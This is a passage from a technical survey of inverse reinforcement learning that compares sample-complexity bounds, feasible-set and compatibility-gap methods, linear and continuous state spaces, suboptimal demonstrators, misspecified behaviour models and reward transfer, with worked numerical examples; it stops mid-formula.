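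RLE's theorem applies only when ε is at most 1/(H⁹S⁶A⁶). With ten states, four actions and ten steps, this limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The bound describes how the number of runs needed grows as ε approaches zero, but it does not predict that number at any accuracy an observer would want.

### Comparison with ordinary offline reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues call the inverse problem "no harder than standard RL" in the offline setting because RLP's bound resembles the bound for finding a good policy from recordings when the reward is known. The resemblance holds except for a factor that depends on the number of pairs (V, c) considered.

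For that ordinary problem, Lazzati and colleagues cite an algorithm by Xie and colleagues (2021) that needs H³SC/ε² runs, with a matching lower bound. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) cites the corresponding optimal rate for discounted problems, SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), with a slightly different coverage coefficient. With S = H = 10 and ε = 1, the ordinary problem takes 10,000C runs. RLP's bound is SH times larger, which is 100 times in this example.

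The factor of H disappears when the evaluation policy is the demonstrator's own. The factor of S has the same cause as the second S in US-IRL's bound. If the observer considers only a short list of pairs, the logarithm of the list's length replaces the factor of S, and "no harder" is then a reasonable answer.

It is less convincing for the full reward mapping. When there are at least as many actions as states, Zhao and colleagues' own lower bound is H²S²C/ε². Up to constants and logarithms, this is S/H times the ordinary rate, so it is higher when S exceeds H. The comparison is rough because ε is error in the mapping in the lower bound and lost return in the ordinary rate.

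### Training an agent or judging an explanation

Suppose two rewards agree about going left and being in the bedroom, but one gives 1 for going right and the other gives −1. The distance between them is zero under Zhao and colleagues' measure when the demonstrator's policy is the evaluation policy. Under Lazzati and colleagues' measure, the distance is 2 if no one goes right in the recordings, because that measure includes the largest difference among unrecorded actions.

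Zhao and colleagues' guarantee therefore suits an observer who wants to train an agent in the same environment. The agent will stay close to what the recordings cover, so it isn't harmed by errors in the estimated reward elsewhere, which can remain large. More runs never reduce the allowance RLP subtracts for going right, so its estimate for that action doesn't converge to the true reward. Lazzati and colleagues also object that RLP's rewards make the demonstrator only approximately optimal, and only when the behaviour policy is close enough to the demonstrator's.

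Lazzati and colleagues' guarantee is suited to judging whether a proposed reward explains the demonstrator. With high probability, every reward in PIRLO's subset makes the demonstrator exactly optimal, however few runs there are, although the subset may be small when there are few runs. Their error measure gives weaker protection for training, because they show that an error of ε can cause a loss in value of up to 2ε/d_b, where d_b is the probability of the rarest recorded combination. If that probability is 0.01, an error of 0.001 can cause a loss of up to 0.2.

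In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues don't sort rewards into sets but compute the smallest and the largest compatibility gap that a candidate could have, given the missing transitions. In the house with the hall, the candidate that favours the hall and the garden has a smallest gap of 0 and a largest gap of 1. Their algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, needs about

H⁴/(d_b ε²) × ln(1/δ) × (S + ln(1/δ))

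runs to estimate the transitions. With S = H = 10, δ = 0.05, ε = 1 and d_b = 0.01, that is about 39 million, a hundredth of PIRLO's additional term for the same visit probability. The two numbers measure ε differently, and CATY-OFF-IRL's bound doesn't include PIRLO's guarantee that the true feasible set lies between the estimates.

CATY-OFF-IRL counts visits to each state and action, so it works only when there are few enough of them to list. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes an offline algorithm for larger environments that uses function approximation instead of a table. It also narrows the feasible set by combining demonstrations from several suboptimal demonstrators.

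## Large and continuous state spaces

Most of the bounds so far grow with the number of states S, which is small only in toy problems. US-IRL's bound grows roughly as S², and a problem whose situations are described by thirty yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ states, about a billion. A driving problem has infinitely many states because a car's position and speed are real numbers, so the bound is useless there.

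Ordinary reinforcement learning handles large or continuous state spaces by assuming structure that lets a learner apply what it finds in one state to others. The same structure helps in the inverse problem only if the observer stops trying to learn the feasible set.

### Linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, d known features φ₁, …, φ_d describe each state and action, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of them:

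r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

p(s′|s, a) = μ₁(s′)φ₁(s, a) + … + μ_d(s′)φ_d(s, a).

The observer can compute the features but doesn't know the weights θ or the functions μ, and both may change from step to step. Abbeel and Ng's method needed only the reward to have this form.

Suppose a hotel has a million rooms, half of them warm, and pressing a button in any room sends the guest to either a random warm room or a random cold one. Let φ₁(s, a) be the probability that button a in room s leads to a warm room, and let φ₂ = 1 − φ₁. Then μ₁ is the uniform distribution over the warm rooms, and μ₂ is the uniform distribution over the cold ones. These two distributions and the features determine all the transition probabilities.

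The average value of the next state is then also a weighted sum of the features, and so is Q(s, a) for every policy. At each step the learner has to estimate d numbers, however many states there are.

### One exception in a million states

The linear structure restricts the environment and the reward, but not the demonstrator's policy. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that leaving the policy unrestricted is enough to make the feasible set unlearnable when S is large.

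In their example, each run lasts one step and starts in a random state. There are two actions and one feature, which is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Every linear reward function therefore gives a reward of θ, the feature's weight, for the first action and 0 for the second, in every state.

If the demonstrator always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If it instead takes the second action in just one state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 and the others require θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 is feasible. These two feasible sets are 1 apart, so any estimate is at least ½ from one of them.

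The observer can tell the two demonstrators apart only by finding the exceptional state, and nothing it sees elsewhere indicates where that state is. Querying k states at random finds it with probability k/S, so with a million states, finding it with 95 per cent probability takes 950,000 queries. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that any method that works for every ε and δ needs at least S queries on some problem, even if the demonstrator is deterministic and can be queried in any state.

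The exceptional demonstrator is a strange one, since it can only be optimal if it is indifferent between the actions everywhere. (A softmax demonstrator with a linear reward would choose with the same probabilities in every state, so this example could not arise.)

Assuming that similar states have similar features doesn't help, because in the example the features are identical in every state. If the demonstrator's chosen actions have similar features in neighbouring states, however, a fine enough grid of queries reveals the whole policy. Lazzati and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the grid has to become finer as the features of different actions get closer together, and it may then need too many points.

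If the observer already knows the demonstrator's policy, about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes are enough to estimate the feasible set, up to logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on S. The obstacle in large state spaces is therefore the number of observations of the demonstrator, whereas in small problems the environment samples far outnumbered those observations.

Lazzati and colleagues extend the negative result to linear mixture MDPs, a related model, and to suboptimal demonstrators. The second extension is weaker than it looks, because the observer needs S queries only to distinguish two nearly identical ranges of θ. Suppose there are a million states and the observer accepts any reward under which the demonstrator loses at most 0.1. The demonstrator without an exception is then consistent with θ from −0.1 to 1, and the demonstrator with one is consistent with θ from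 −0.1000001 to 1.

### Scoring a reward instead of listing them all

A small tolerance removes the problem because an exception in one state in a million hardly affects the demonstrator's return. The compatibility gap measures this effect as the best value under a candidate reward minus the demonstrator's value. For θ = 1, the exception raises the gap from 0 to 0.000001.

Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the gap with a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and always eats the muffin:

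| Candidate | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly better | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup slightly better, cake awful | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The feasible set excludes the last three candidates without distinguishing between them. The gap distinguishes the second from the fourth, but not from the third. The third is wrong about both the cake and the soup, but the demonstrations can't reveal this mistake because they show only that the person eats muffins.

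Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the gap in four steps:

1. Explore the environment without any reward, using an existing method for reward-free exploration. This step ignores the demonstrations.
2. When a candidate arrives, compute its average return over the demonstrated trajectories.
3. Use the exploration data to compute the best value that any policy could achieve under the candidate.
4. Subtract the second result from the third, and accept the candidate if the difference is below a threshold.

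Consider the two-room house with a 10-step horizon, no discounting and a start in the cold room. The candidate assigns 1 to each step in the cold room and 0.9 to each step in the warm one. Suppose the demonstrator spends an average of 1.3 steps in the cold room and 8.7 in the warm one. The demonstrator's estimated value under the candidate is then 1.3 + 0.9 × 8.7 = 9.13. In the exploration data, an agent that stays put remains in the cold room, so the best value is 10. The estimated gap is 0.87, and the true gap is 0.867. If the estimate is accurate to within 0.25, the observer can safely reject the candidate at a threshold of 0.5.

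The observer can use the same data to test other candidate rewards. Under the original reward, which is 1 in the warm room and 0 in the cold room, the demonstrator's estimated value is 8.7. If the observer estimates the door's success rate from the exploration data as 0.7 instead of 0.75, the estimated best value is 8.57. Although a true gap is never negative, the estimated gap is then −0.13, and the observer accepts the candidate.

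If every estimate is within ε of the true gap, an observer that sets its threshold at x + ε accepts every reward with a gap of at most x, and none with a gap above x + 2ε. If it sets the threshold at x − ε instead, it accepts no reward with a gap above x, but rejects some with smaller gaps.

### Demonstrations and exploration episodes

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of demonstrations needed for a single candidate. If rewards range from −1 to 1, and half of ε and half of δ are allowed for estimating the demonstrator's value, then n = 8H² ln(4/δ)/ε². With H = 10, ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, that is about 56,000 trajectories. The candidate in the worked example needs only 114 because its returns all lie between 9.1 and 10.

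CATY-IRL's theorem is more demanding because it covers all candidates at once. The table omits constants and further logarithms from its bounds. The figures in brackets are for S = 1,000, A = 4, d = 10, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Each episode is a run of H steps.

| Setting | Demonstrations, n | Exploration episodes, m |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² (12 million) | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² (4 billion) |
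| Tabular, linear rewards | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² (30,000) | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² (4 billion) |
| Linear MDP | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² (30,000) | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² (13 million) |

In the tabular case, the observer estimates how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, so n grows with SA. With linear rewards, it only has to estimate the demonstrator's average features, as in feature matching. If the transitions are also linear, the amount of exploration doesn't depend on S either, so the last row would be the same with a million states. Linear exploration isn't always the best choice, though, because its bound includes a factor of H⁵. With these values of A, d, H and δ, the tabular exploration bound is lower for up to about 55 states.

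In both tabular rows, the S in the brackets disappears if the observer has only a few candidates and specifies them before exploring. This reduces the number of episodes from 4 billion to 12 million.

Unlike the number of queries for the feasible set, the number of demonstrations here grows as 1/ε², because the observer has to estimate an average rather than just check which actions occur. But the observer no longer has to know the probability of the demonstrator's rarest action.

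Lazzati and colleagues also prove lower bounds on exploration in tabular problems. Every method needs at least on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes for a single candidate reward, and H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² to cover all rewards. CATY-IRL matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors. A similar proof raises the lower bound for reward-free exploration to the same rate, which increases its figure in the earlier comparison of lower bounds from 16 million to 52 million.

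These bounds don't cover demonstrations, and there is no lower bound for linear MDPs. The paper behind them includes no experiments and describes the linear MDP assumption as too strong for many real applications.

The later work in *Reward Compatibility* adds demonstrators whose loss under the true reward lies between known limits L and U. A candidate's score is then the distance from its gap to that interval. In the worked example, a gap of 0.87 scores 0 if the demonstrator loses between 0.5 and 1, and 0.37 if it loses at most 0.5. Only the last step of the algorithm changes. An error in the gap can't become a larger error in this distance, so the sample sizes grow at the same rates. (A related algorithm, CATY-UL, scores attitudes to risk instead of rewards.)

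### The zero reward

Every behaviour is optimal under the zero reward, so its gap is always zero. A critic can object that we learn little about what anyone values from a test that the zero reward always passes.

Lazzati and colleagues answer the general form of this objection by arguing that the framework has the same limits as the feasible set, which also contains the zero reward. They argue that no refinement of the target can identify the true reward without further information, such as stated preferences. An observer with prior knowledge can also narrow the list of candidate rewards.

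This reply doesn't address scale, which the gap handles worse than the feasible set does. Scaling down an infeasible reward leaves it infeasible but reduces its gap. In the 10-step house, the reward "1 in the cold room, 0 in the warm one" has a gap of 8.67. Multiplying that reward by 0.05 reduces the gap to 0.43, which passes a threshold of 0.5. An observer can prevent this by requiring the best and worst policies to differ in value by a fixed amount under every candidate reward, which also excludes the zero reward.

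The zero reward can fail even without rescaling when demonstrators are suboptimal. If the observer knows that the demonstrator loses at least L > 0, the zero reward scores L instead of 0.

### Continuous states and smooth dynamics

A linear MDP can have continuous states, but someone has to supply the right features. An alternative is to assume that the dynamics are smooth and to approximate them with standard functions such as sines and cosines.

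Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, do this for states between −1 and 1 and a finite number of actions. They assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, so their bound counts transitions and not demonstrations. For each action, they write the probability density of the next state as

p(s′|s) = Σ Zᵢⱼ bᵢ(s′) bⱼ(s),

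where b₁, b₂, … are the standard functions, and keep only the first k of them. The observer then has k² coefficients to estimate. It draws n random states, samples a next state from each, and averages 2bᵢ(s′)bⱼ(s) over the pairs.

The rest follows Komanduru and Honorio's linear programme for finite problems, except that it can check only a finite grid of states. If every state lies within c of a grid point and the cost of deviating changes with slope at most ρ, the cost can fall by at most cρ between checks. The margin β therefore has to exceed cρ, and the theorem requires, for each action,

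n ≥ 512k² / ((β − cρ)²(½ − γz)⁴) × ln(2k²A/δ),

where z is an upper limit on the sum of absolute coefficients in any row of Z and must be below 1/(2γ). With k = 10, A = 3, δ = 0.05, β − cρ = 0.1 and γz = ¼, this is about 12 billion transitions per action.

The number of functions k depends on how smooth the dynamics are. Using sines and cosines, Dexter and colleagues assume a bound on a sixth derivative of the density, taken three times in s and three times in s′. The truncation error then shrinks as 1/k², and with a tighter bound on z, the amount of data required grows as log(1/(βδ))/β³. Halving the margin β takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times in the finite case.

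In simulations with random polynomial dynamics, the logarithm of the failure rate fell linearly with n/k², as the theorem predicts. The simulations used γ = 0.7 and z = 1.45, but the theorem requires z below 0.71, so the results support the form of the bound in a case the proof doesn't cover.

The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of coordinates. If a state has three coordinates and each needs 10 functions, their products give 1,000 functions, and the factor k² rises from 100 for one coordinate to a million for three. Dexter and colleagues doubt that any method can avoid exponential growth in general, because the number of states in a finite problem also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. They prove an exception for problems whose coordinates split into groups that evolve independently. The observer can then solve each group separately and add up the rewards.

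### Random checks and the demonstrator's averages

*Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) allows continuous actions as well as continuous states, and the demonstrator may follow any policy, even one that depends on the past. It makes a milder smoothness assumption, that a small change in the state or action changes the cost, and the average of any smooth function of the next state, at most in proportion.

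They work with costs, which are negative rewards. For a candidate cost and a value function u, the penalty for an action is

cost(s, a) + γ × (average of u over next states) − u(s).

This is the penalty c from the feasible-set formula. The candidate passes if, for some u, every penalty is above −ε and the demonstrator's expected total discounted penalty is below ε. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that a candidate passes exactly when the demonstrator is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal. With γ = 0.9, the test accepts a compatibility gap of up to 11ε.

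The penalties must add up to 1 over all states and actions, which excludes trivial answers. A constant cost makes every penalty zero at the true values, so it can't satisfy the exact conditions. In the original two-room house, the two penalties are 0.75 each and add up to 1.5, so the original reward qualifies once it is multiplied by ⅔. The requirement also fixes the reward's scale, but it rules out the true reward if the demonstrator is indifferent between all actions.

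The problem still has infinitely many unknowns and infinitely many conditions, so Kamoutsi and colleagues build the cost and u from a finite list of basis functions and check the penalties at randomly drawn states and actions. A linear programme then finds the combination with the smallest ε.

Random checks become less effective as the dimension grows. Suppose the penalty has slope at most 1 and violates its condition by 0.1 at some point in the interior of a unit cube. It then violates the condition throughout a ball of radius 0.1 around that point. In two dimensions, the ball fills 3 per cent of the space, and 94 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it. In six dimensions, the same chance requires about 580,000 checks.

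The number of demonstrations doesn't have to grow in this way. The demonstrator's expected total of penalties equals its expected cost minus the average of u at the start. The demonstrations therefore serve only to estimate the average total of each of the cost's basis functions, which play much the same role as Abbeel and Ng's features. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of trajectories needed for these estimates grows with the logarithm of the number of basis functions. But more demonstrations don't help if no combination of basis functions comes close to the true cost and its value function. The error bound of Kamoutsi and colleagues contains a term proportional to that mismatch, and only better basis functions reduce it.

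## Suboptimal demonstrators, wrong behaviour models and changed environments

Most guarantees assume that the demonstrator is optimal or that its mistakes follow the softmax formula. People often fit neither description, for example because they take bad routes out of habit or discount the future more steeply than the observer thinks. More data does not correct a wrong assumption about the demonstrator, and the resulting error may only appear when someone uses the inferred reward in a new environment.

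### A weaker demonstrator beside an optimal one

An observer can learn from a suboptimal demonstrator without a model of its mistakes if it knows a limit on how much reward they lose. Suppose one demonstrator is optimal and a second loses at most ξ compared with the first from any starting state. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add this condition to the feasible set. In their example, two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same place. The optimal demonstrator takes the first action, so r₁ ≥ r₂. The other takes the second, so r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 removes a quarter of the feasible pairs of rewards, and a limit of 0.1 removes 81 per cent.

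In general, the limit restricts the penalties c in the feasible-set formula. The second demonstrator's loss is the total of the penalties it incurs, so from every starting state

Σ (discounted visits to s) × (probability of taking a in s) × c(s, a) ≤ ξ.

Suppose the second demonstrator in the two-room house sits still in both rooms. If it starts in the cold room, it makes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 discounted visits there, so a limit of ξ on its loss caps the penalty for sitting in the cold at ξ/5. Under the original reward, that penalty is 0.75 and the loss is 3.75. A limit of 4 is therefore correct and caps the penalty at 0.8, while a limit of 2 would cap it at 0.4 and exclude the true reward. Neither limit restricts the penalty for leaving the warm room, because the second demonstrator never leaves it.

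The feasible set shrinks most when the second demonstrator behaves very differently from the optimal one but loses little by it. An upper limit on this loss never excludes the constant reward. The published version of the paper, *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also allows a lower limit, which excludes it.

That version also shows how to derive a limit on the second demonstrator's loss without knowing the reward. If the second demonstrator maximises the same reward with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, it loses at most 2|γ − γ′|/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, this is 1.8. For γ′ = 0.8 it is 10, which is the largest loss possible with rewards between 0 and 1, so the limit adds no information.

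The smaller feasible set costs extra data. In the protocol of Poiani and colleagues, each request to a simulator returns a next state and one action from every demonstrator. Every method needs at least on the order of

SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

requests on some problem, which is the rate for an optimal demonstrator alone. If ξ is below π_min, there is a second lower bound of order

(ξ/π_min)² × S log(1/δ)/(π_min ε²),

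where π_min is now the smallest probability with which a suboptimal demonstrator takes any of its actions.

The number of queries to an optimal demonstrator does not depend on ε, because only which actions it takes matters. With a suboptimal demonstrator, how often it takes each action also matters. If it takes a bad action with probability π in a single choice, the penalty for that action is at most ξ/π. After N observations, the error in the estimate of π is about √(π/N), which changes this bound by about (ξ/π²)√(π/N). Setting this change equal to ε gives N = (ξ/π)²/(πε²). For π = 0.1, ξ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that is 250 observations.

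Uniform sampling matches both lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, when ξ is at most π_min. When ξ is larger, there is a gap between its upper bound and the lower bounds. For S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first lower bound is 5.2 million requests, ignoring constants. With π_min = 0.1 and ξ = 1, the upper bound for uniform sampling is 520 million. Poiani and colleagues do not know whether the lower or the upper bound is loose.

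### Several demonstrators and no optimal one

Often no demonstrator in the data is optimal. A single demonstrator whose suboptimality has a known limit leaves a larger feasible set of rewards than an optimal one would, but several can narrow the set together. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues give each demonstrator k its own limit ξₖ and keep only the rewards for which every demonstrator is within its limit.

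They describe a policy by its occupancy d, the discounted share of time it spends on each state and action. The policy's average reward r·d is the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a). To fix the scale, they require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. For each demonstrator k, r·dₖ must be within ξₖ of the best possible average.

The best possible average is not a linear function of the reward, but a standard device gets around this. Let v be any table of values with v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γΣp(s′|s, a)v(s′) for every state and action. Such a table is never below the optimal values, and the optimal values themselves qualify. The reward therefore satisfies every limit exactly when some such v satisfies

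(1 − γ) × (average of v at the start) − r·dₖ ≤ ξₖ for every k.

These conditions are linear in r and v, so a linear programme can check them all at once.

A new demonstrator shrinks the joint set exactly when it would lose more than its limit under some reward in the set. Suppose the earlier demonstrators use only 20 state-action pairs and the new one spends 10 per cent of its time on other pairs. If the reward is 1/20 on each of the 20 pairs and 0 on the others, the earlier demonstrators are optimal, but the new one loses 0.1/20 = 0.005. The new demonstrator therefore removes that reward if its limit is below 0.005.

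Kim and colleagues then prove two upper bounds on how much the true optimal policy could lose under the worst reward left in the joint set. They assume that the declared limits do not exclude any of the rewards the observer is looking for.

The first bound requires nearly optimal demonstrators. For any mixture of them, the loss is at most the total difference between the mixture's occupancy and the optimal one, plus the weighted average of the limits on the demonstrators' own losses. If the difference is 0.06 and the average limit is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.08. The mixture itself loses at most 0.02, and moving to the optimal occupancy changes the average reward by at most 0.06 because no reward exceeds 1.

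The second bound does not require anyone to be nearly optimal. It guarantees a loss of at most x if the demonstrators can expose every bad reward r̃, meaning one under which the optimal policy loses more than x. To expose r̃, there must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that

- k loses between ξₖ − x and ξₖ under r′;
- the optimal policy's lead over k is larger under r̃ than under r′.

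Under r̃, demonstrator k's loss equals the optimal policy's loss plus the amount by which that policy outperforms k. This sum is more than x + (ξₖ − x) = ξₖ, the limit on k's loss, so r̃ is ruled out.

Kim and colleagues call this condition sufficient coverage, but it requires more than a demonstration of every good action. Suppose half of a kitchen's orders are for soup and half for bread. One cook makes soup well and bread badly, and the other does the reverse, so together they demonstrate both good methods. If the true reward is ½ for each good method, each cook loses ¼. Each would also lose ¼ if the reward were ½ for each bad method, so knowing that each cook loses at most ¼ cannot rule out this reversed reward.

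The second bound does not apply to the kitchen, because the optimal policy does no better than either cook under the reversed reward. The same is true under any reward placed entirely on choices the optimal policy never makes. So the theorem as stated cannot guarantee an x below the largest share of time a policy could spend on one such choice. A limit may still exclude such a reward directly, if the demonstrator loses too much by neglecting that choice.

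### Fitting one reward to everybody

A more common approach is to fit a single reward to all the demonstrators' choices by maximum likelihood, with a softmax temperature λ for each demonstrator. The softmax formula makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), so a low temperature means nearly optimal choices and a high one means nearly uniform choices. Kim and colleagues show that this can fail however much data there is. Suppose there are two actions, and one demonstrator takes the better action 99 per cent of the time while the others always take the worse one. If the observer assigns a temperature of 0.1 to the first demonstrator and 1 to each of the others, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the fitted reward for the worse action at least 0.5 higher than for the better one.

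The joint feasible set excludes that reward because the good demonstrator would lose at least 0.495 under it, which exceeds that demonstrator's limit of 0.01. But in this example the observer can tell from the limits which demonstrator to trust. The example also fixes the temperatures before fitting the reward, so it doesn't cover methods that estimate the temperatures.

Learning a reward from ranked demonstrators can fail even when one of them is optimal. Suppose the optimal demonstrator takes the first of three actions, two mediocre ones take the second 99 per cent of the time and the first otherwise, and a bad one takes the third. The observer knows only that each of the other three demonstrators beats the bad one. Two of these three comparisons mainly favour the second action, so the best-fitting reward function rewards only that action, even though the first is optimal. Knowing that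 the optimal demonstrator beats the mediocre ones would supply the missing information.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with the likelihood approach on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. In one test, demonstrator k knew how to use k portals, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew a single, different portal. The table gives the optimal policy's mean loss under the learned reward, over 20 random maps:

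| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

A constant reward would score zero on this measure, which is the best possible score. The method avoids choosing a constant reward by selecting the reward from the joint set that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. Part of the method's success may therefore come from this selection rule rather than from the limits.

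They also fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool. They tested whether the model scored a correct solution above one that used a single wrong tool. The feasible-set method succeeded in 63.7 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five, while the likelihood method averaged 32.3 per cent.

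None of Kim and colleagues' theorems is a finite-sample bound, because they all take the occupancies as known. For a single candidate reward, Hoeffding's inequality indicates how many trajectories might be needed to estimate them. Estimating the average rewards of 20 demonstrators to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence that all 20 estimates are that accurate, takes about 1,340 trajectories from each. With the 100 trajectories used on the grid, the guaranteed error is 0.18, larger than the limit of 0.1 that the experiment set for every demonstrator.

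### Bias that more data does not remove

When the observer's model of the demonstrator is wrong, the error in the estimated reward has two parts. The first is the difference between the estimate and the value it would converge to with unlimited data, which usually shrinks as 1/√n. The second is the bias, the difference between that value and the true reward, which stays the same however large n is.

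Suppose a diner repeatedly chooses between a coffee now, worth 1, and a meal that arrives five steps later, worth 2. The diner follows the softmax formula with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The meal's discounted value is 0.8⁵ × 2 ≈ 0.66, so the diner chooses it about 41 per cent of the time. An observer who knows λ and the value of the coffee, but assumes a discount factor of 0.95, will eventually conclude that the meal is worth 0.66/0.95⁵ ≈ 0.85.

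After 100 choices, the observer's 95 per cent interval for the meal runs from about 0.33 to 1.36, so the observer can't tell which option is better. After 10,000 choices, the interval runs from 0.80 to 0.90, and the observer is confident that the coffee is better, although the meal is worth twice as much.

An agent trained on this estimate with the same wrong discount factor behaves correctly as long as the delay is five steps, but it orders the coffee if the kitchen starts serving the meal immediately.

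Assuming the wrong temperature does less damage. Doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves softmax choices unchanged, so an observer who assumes λ = 2 when the truth is 1 infers rewards that are twice the true ones, apart from shaping, and still ranks policies correctly. The mistake matters if the observer compares the rewards with something on another scale, such as a price, or if the demonstrator's temperature varies between states.

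Other mistakes can be much worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the behaviour model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This can happen when one action is rare. If a softmax demonstrator with λ = 1 takes the worse of two actions once in a thousand choices, the actions differ in value by ln 999 ≈ 6.9. Suppose that one choice in fifty is a slip in which either action is equally likely. The worse action then appears in 1.1 per cent of choices, and an observer who ignores slips infers a difference of 4.5.

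The observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If it doesn't know that a road was closed, it may conclude that the driver dislikes that road. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which such mistakes were sometimes catastrophic.

### Learning the behaviour model as well

Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot infer both a demonstrator's reward and its way of choosing from behaviour alone, so trying to infer them together is not a way to avoid bias. The demonstrator in the two-room house may be a competent agent that likes warmth, an agent that likes cold but always picks the worst action for itself, or an agent that goes to the warm room out of habit, whatever its tastes. These agents behave identically in every situation, so no observation can distinguish them.

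They argue that preferring simple explanations does not help either. The explanations based on habit or perverse choice are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account of human tastes and biases may be much longer.

This means an observer cannot learn from behaviour without assumptions about the demonstrator, as Armstrong and Mindermann concluded. One such assumption is a limit on losses. The reward for being in the cold room had a compatibility gap of 3.75, so a tight limit excludes the perverse agent. But it does not exclude the creature of habit, which might be indifferent between the rooms.

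*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two other ways to reduce the error: adding known details of human behaviour to the model by hand, and learning the model from data. The observer can learn the model if it already knows the rewards for some tasks, because people's behaviour in those tasks reveals their biases. It still has to assume that people have the same biases in the new task.

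### Errors that grow in a new environment

Even with the right behaviour model, a small error at home can become a large one in a new environment that sends the agent to states the recordings barely cover. In the hundred runs of a hundred steps described at the start, only about 133 of the 10,000 choices came from the cold room. If every choice is equally informative, the squared error of a room's estimate is inversely proportional to the number of choices observed there. In a house where the agent is stuck in the cold room, the average squared error, weighted by the time the agent spends in each room, is then about 38 times what it is at home.

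Reward shaping also causes errors in a new environment, as in the example of the door nailed shut, and more data from the original environment does not reduce them.

Demonstrations from a second environment can remove this ambiguity. Suppose a softmax demonstrator acts in two houses with the same discount factor, and the door works with probability q₁ in the first and q₂ in the second. Each house determines the reward up to a potential, Φ in the first house and Φ′ in the second. A change to the reward goes unnoticed in both only if it is a shaping in both. For staying put, this requires Φ = Φ′ in each room. For trying the door, it then requires

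γ(q₁ − q₂)(Φ(warm) − Φ(cold)) = 0.

If q₁ and q₂ differ, the two potentials must be equal, and only an added constant remains undetermined. This is a small case of Cao and colleagues' result on two environments.

The same equation explains their warning about environments that are nearly alike. Suppose estimation errors make the right-hand side e instead of zero. With γ = 0.8 and door probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the error in the potential is 2.5e. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.70, it is 25e, so reaching the same accuracy takes about a hundred times as many demonstrations.

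Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that a reward can be identifiable from perfectly known policies and still fail to transfer when it is learned from finitely many demonstrations. They measure how different the environments are by the angles between their sets of possible shapings. If the angles are large enough, an agent trained on the learned reward does nearly as well as possible under any transition probabilities. They also give a condition under which a reward learned in one environment transfers to environments close to it.

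### Solving for both environments at once

The usual way to transfer a reward is to estimate it in the original environment, then plan in the new one as if the estimate were correct. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) compare this two-stage method with one that does the estimation and planning jointly. They assume a softmax demonstrator in the original environment and recorded transitions from both environments. To choose among rewards that differ by shaping, they fix the reward of a reference action, such as giving a patient no treatment.

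Each environment has an equation that its values must satisfy. In the two-stage method, any error in solving the home environment's equation directly adds error to the estimated reward. The joint method adds a correction to the new environment's equation. If an error in the home values raises the reward passed on by 0.3, the correction falls by 0.3, so small errors of this kind cancel. Neither method removes errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

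For the joint method, the mean squared error in the new environment's Q-values is at most

4M₁√(2 ln(2N₁/δ)/m₁) + 4M₂√(2 ln(2N₂/δ)/m₂)

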